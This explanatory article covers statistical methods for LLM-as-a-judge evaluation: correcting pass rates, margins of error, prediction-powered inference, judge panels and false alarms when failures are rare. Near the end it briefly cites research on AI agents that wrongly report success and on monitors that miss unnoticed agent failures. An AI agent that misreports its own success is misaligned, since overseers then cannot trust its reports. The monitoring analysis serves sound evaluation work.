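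Pinning a judge to a dated version avoids unplanned changes, but some providers don't offer dated versions, and those that do can withdraw them. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli halfway through the study. Evaluators can afford regular checks, since the audit's 110,571 calls cost about $460.

Sunkavalli also tested scoring each criterion in a separate call, which Anthropic recommends for rubrics. ENEM examiners give each essay five sub-scores. When a judge gives all five in one call, its overall assessment of the essay may affect each of them, which researchers call a *halo effect*. With one call per sub-score, the unexplained correlation between a judge's sub-scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16 in the median case. This supports separate calls when the sub-scores themselves matter, such as in feedback to a student, but it doesn't show that the total becomes more accurate.

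### The choice of rating scale

The grading scale can also affect how well a judge's scores match human ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 70 out of 100.

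In one study, the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure of agreement falls when one side is consistently harsher. With 150 items, the difference between the 0–5 and 0–100 results could easily be chance.

The best scale also varied by task. The 0–100 scale did best for rating how similar two sentences are, and 0–10 did best for open-ended answers, although each task had only 25 items. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.816, and a small Mistral model's was 0.596.

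The six models' average score had a reliability of 0.944 across all items but only 0.573 for summaries, a subjective task, compared with 0.930 for the human average. Pooling very different items makes agreement look high, because almost any rater can tell a toxic statement from a harmless one. An evaluator who needs a judge for summaries should therefore test it on summaries. A scale of 0 to 5 is a reasonable default, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify changing a scale that already works.

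### Correcting a pass rate

For pass-or-fail verdicts, two error rates take the place of severity. An evaluator can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, which is a set of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues then apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula for the observed pass rate for the true one:

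true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passed 60% of a system's answers. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the same judge passed 25% of answers, the corrected rate would be about −8%, because this judge would be expected to pass 30% of answers even if all of them were wrong. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero. A result far below zero suggests that the judge's estimated error rates are wrong for this system.

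The method also works for grades with more than two levels, but you then have to estimate the probability of each reported grade for each true grade. A six-point scale has 30 such error rates instead of two, so the calibration set has to be much larger.

### The margin of error and the number of labels

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The judge has graded a limited number of answers, and people have labelled a limited number for calibration. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

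1.96 / J × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ]

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ answers that people labelled bad, and the sensitivity q₁ comes from m₁ answers that they labelled good. Youden's J is q₀ + q₁ − 1.

Suppose the judge in the example graded 1,000 answers, and people labelled 100 good and 100 bad answers for calibration. The corrected estimate would have a margin of about 10 points, so the interval would run from 40% to 60%. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin would be 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

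Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide when the observed rate with this judge is 30%. That observed rate implies a true rate of zero, so the interval is cut off at zero, which makes it narrower. At an observed rate of 60%, the formula above requires about 640 labels.

The best split of labels between good and bad answers depends on the pass rate. If most of a system's answers are good, the judge's mistakes on good answers matter more, so most of the labels should go to good answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad answers to get rough error rates, then dividing the remaining labels accordingly.

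People could instead grade 385 randomly chosen answers and ignore the judge, which would give the same 10-point interval around 50%. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 0.85, and even then only for some true rates. When both are 0.9, the corrected judge does better than the same number of human grades alone if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%.

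None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge meets the condition depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, an alternative from 2023, starts from the human grades and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

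Suppose people pass 52% of 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge passes 61% of them but only 60% of the other 1,000. The labelled sample was probably slightly better than average, so the estimate should be a little below 52%. The weight λ determines how much of that one-point gap to subtract, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate is 51.5%.

Fiedler uses a version called PPI++, which sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts carry no information, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human grades. The Rogan-Gladen correction instead divides by J, so its margin of error grows without limit as J approaches zero.

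The table gives each method's approximate 95% margin of error when the true rate is 50%, people label 200 answers, and the judge grades another 1,000.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 10 points | 5 points |
| Human grades alone | 7 points | 7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6 points | 4 points |

Prediction-powered inference is the best of the three in both columns, but it needs labels from the same population as the answers under test. Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from an old system that was right 25% of the time to test a new system that is right 50% of the time. The first judge in the table passes 45% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones. With λ at 1, the estimate for the new system is 25 + (60 − 45) = 40%, which is 10 points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 50% if the judge's error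 rates haven't changed.

A correction based on too few labels can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never reproduced the human ranking exactly, while the corrected ones did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the raw verdicts matched it in 86% of trials and the corrected ones in 46%. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected verdicts matched it in 75% of trials and the raw ones in 61%.

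All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so mistakes in the labels carry over into the corrected score.

### Sharing a calibration set between models

An evaluator who compares many models may want to label one model's answers and reuse the judge's error rates for the others. This works only if the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on every model's answers.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on its answers are both 0.9. Model B is right 55% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on B is only 0.7, while its sensitivity is still 0.9. The judge marks 58% of A's answers correct and 63% of B's.

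| Model | True rate | Judge's report | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with its own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 63% | 66% | 55% |

The shared correction makes the comparison slightly worse, since B's false lead grows from 5 points to 6. It subtracts the false acceptances that a specificity of 0.9 would produce, which are far fewer than B actually received. It then divides by J, which enlarges the remaining error. Fiedler derives a general formula for the error in B's corrected rate:

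error = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here θ is B's true rate, the differences are B's value minus A's, and J is the judge's value on A. In the example, the error is [0 − 0.45 × (−0.2)] / 0.8, or about 11 points. If J were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same difference in specificity would produce twice the error.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions with the same two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen's answers. PPI++ used as many labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and separate correction used twice as many.

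| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also gave the wrong sign, at −21.8 points. Most of the error came from unequal sensitivity, since Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The raw gap of −12.7 points already had the wrong sign, and dividing it by Qwen's J of 0.38 nearly tripled it.

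Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because the judge was told to assess the reasoning, and a model can choose the right letter after reasoning poorly. But an evaluator who wanted to know each model's accuracy would still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In biology, separate calibration removed the confident error but didn't give a useful answer. The judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead three times too large.

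The law result shows that a comparison between models can be accurate by luck. The raw verdicts overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points, and the difference between the models came out almost exactly right only because these errors were nearly equal.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Finding no clear difference in J isn't enough to justify using the same correction for different models. In mathematics, the interval for that difference included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied.

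### Panels of judges

A panel can't replace calibration, because its members tend to share mistakes. With K votes and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Yang, Hou and Yang estimated ρ for repeated calls to the same judge on LLMBar. For the Qwen3 models it was 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were worth little more than one. For MiniMax's models it was about 0.7, which makes five votes worth about 1.3. Once the researchers allowed for this correlation, they could predict a panel's accuracy to within 2 points. Assuming independent errors typically overstated or understated it by 8 or 9.

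Disagreements within a panel can still show which cases need human review. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) gives an example from a telecoms system that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. The system's original judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.04). Better prompts raised kappa to 0.37 at most, while switching to the open model Qwen3.6-27B raised it to 0.72.

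The study then used three strong judges and accepted only unanimous verdicts, which settled 89.7% of cases with a kappa of 0.79. Some of the improvement must come from setting aside the other 10%, which were probably harder. The method is still useful if people grade those cases, but it depends on having good judges.

### Rare failures

Even a very accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 100 serious failures, a rate of 0.1%. A judge catches all 100 but also flags 5% of the acceptable conversations, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are genuine, is

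100 / (100 + 4,995) = 2.0%

This judge has a J of 0.95. If 10% of conversations were failures, its precision would be 69%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, its false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct.

The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help much here either. If people label 1,000 acceptable conversations and the judge flags 5% of them, the margin of error on the false-alarm rate is about 1.4 points. That is more than ten times the failure rate the evaluator is trying to estimate.

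Precision can be low even for more common failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the study of agents that wrongly report success, tested a fast statistical classifier and model judges and concluded that neither was precise enough for monitoring. At a setting that flagged 10% of transcripts, half the flags were false alarms.

MagicSchool had this problem on a large scale. Over six months, its judges ran 2.5 million evaluations and flagged about 140,000 failures. When a second model rechecked the flags, it disagreed with 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues then made three changes to the company's 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure:

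- *Unanimous panels.* Most evaluators now run the same judge up to three, four or five times and raise a flag only if every run fails the response. The first pass ends the check, which keeps the cost down.
- *A different judge for each job.* Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 handles most checks of structure and mathematics.
- *Narrower rubrics.* Many now require a violation to be unambiguous, or to affect the response as a whole. The old rubric for sycophancy, for example, could fail a response for containing three phrases of praise, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections.

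The team tested the evaluators on 2,482 synthetic cases. Before the changes, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were genuine (0.6% precision). Afterwards, they raised 88, of which 43 were genuine (49% precision). Reviewers used fixed rules to check some of the first set of flags but checked all of the second by hand, so the precision figures aren't exactly comparable, though the difference in checking can't explain the drop in the number of flags.

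The precision on live traffic could be much lower than 49%. Rohlfs and colleagues used synthetic cases because serious failures are too rare in real use to measure directly. If failures were ten times rarer than in the benchmark and false alarms stayed as common, only about 9% of flags would be correct. The team also chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases.

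Running a judge repeatedly also can't remove a false alarm that it raises every time. One evaluator runs GPT-5.4 five times to check whether a response covers everything the user asked for, and reviewers still judged all 20 of its remaining flags to be false.

To check that the stricter rules hadn't made the evaluators miss serious problems, the team wrote another 570 cases with obvious, severe failures. The new evaluators caught all of them. But most of the old evaluators had caught all of theirs too, so the test was too easy to show much about how far the changes reduced detection. Each evaluator also had only 12 to 79 cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, even for failures this obvious.

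The severe cases also can't show how often the evaluators miss milder failures, where requiring a unanimous verdict is most likely to matter. If a judge recognises a borderline failure 80% of the time and its runs are independent, all five runs would catch it only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Correlated runs would miss fewer of these failures, but they would also remove fewer false alarms. MagicSchool records split verdicts separately, so grading a random sample of those by hand would be a good way to look for missed failures. People would also need to grade a large sample of responses that passed on the first run, because finding no failures in 3,000 of them would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%.

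A monitor that raises no flags provides even less evidence. The one in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which looks for otherwise unnoticed failures by an AI agent, flagged nothing in its first 12 days with the power to enforce its verdicts. Following a rule they had set beforehand, the researchers reported its precision as undefined instead of calling the period a success. An inactive monitor would also raise no flags, and during development a faulty integration had left this one inactive without alerting anyone. Planting a known failure from time to time would show whether the monitor is still working.
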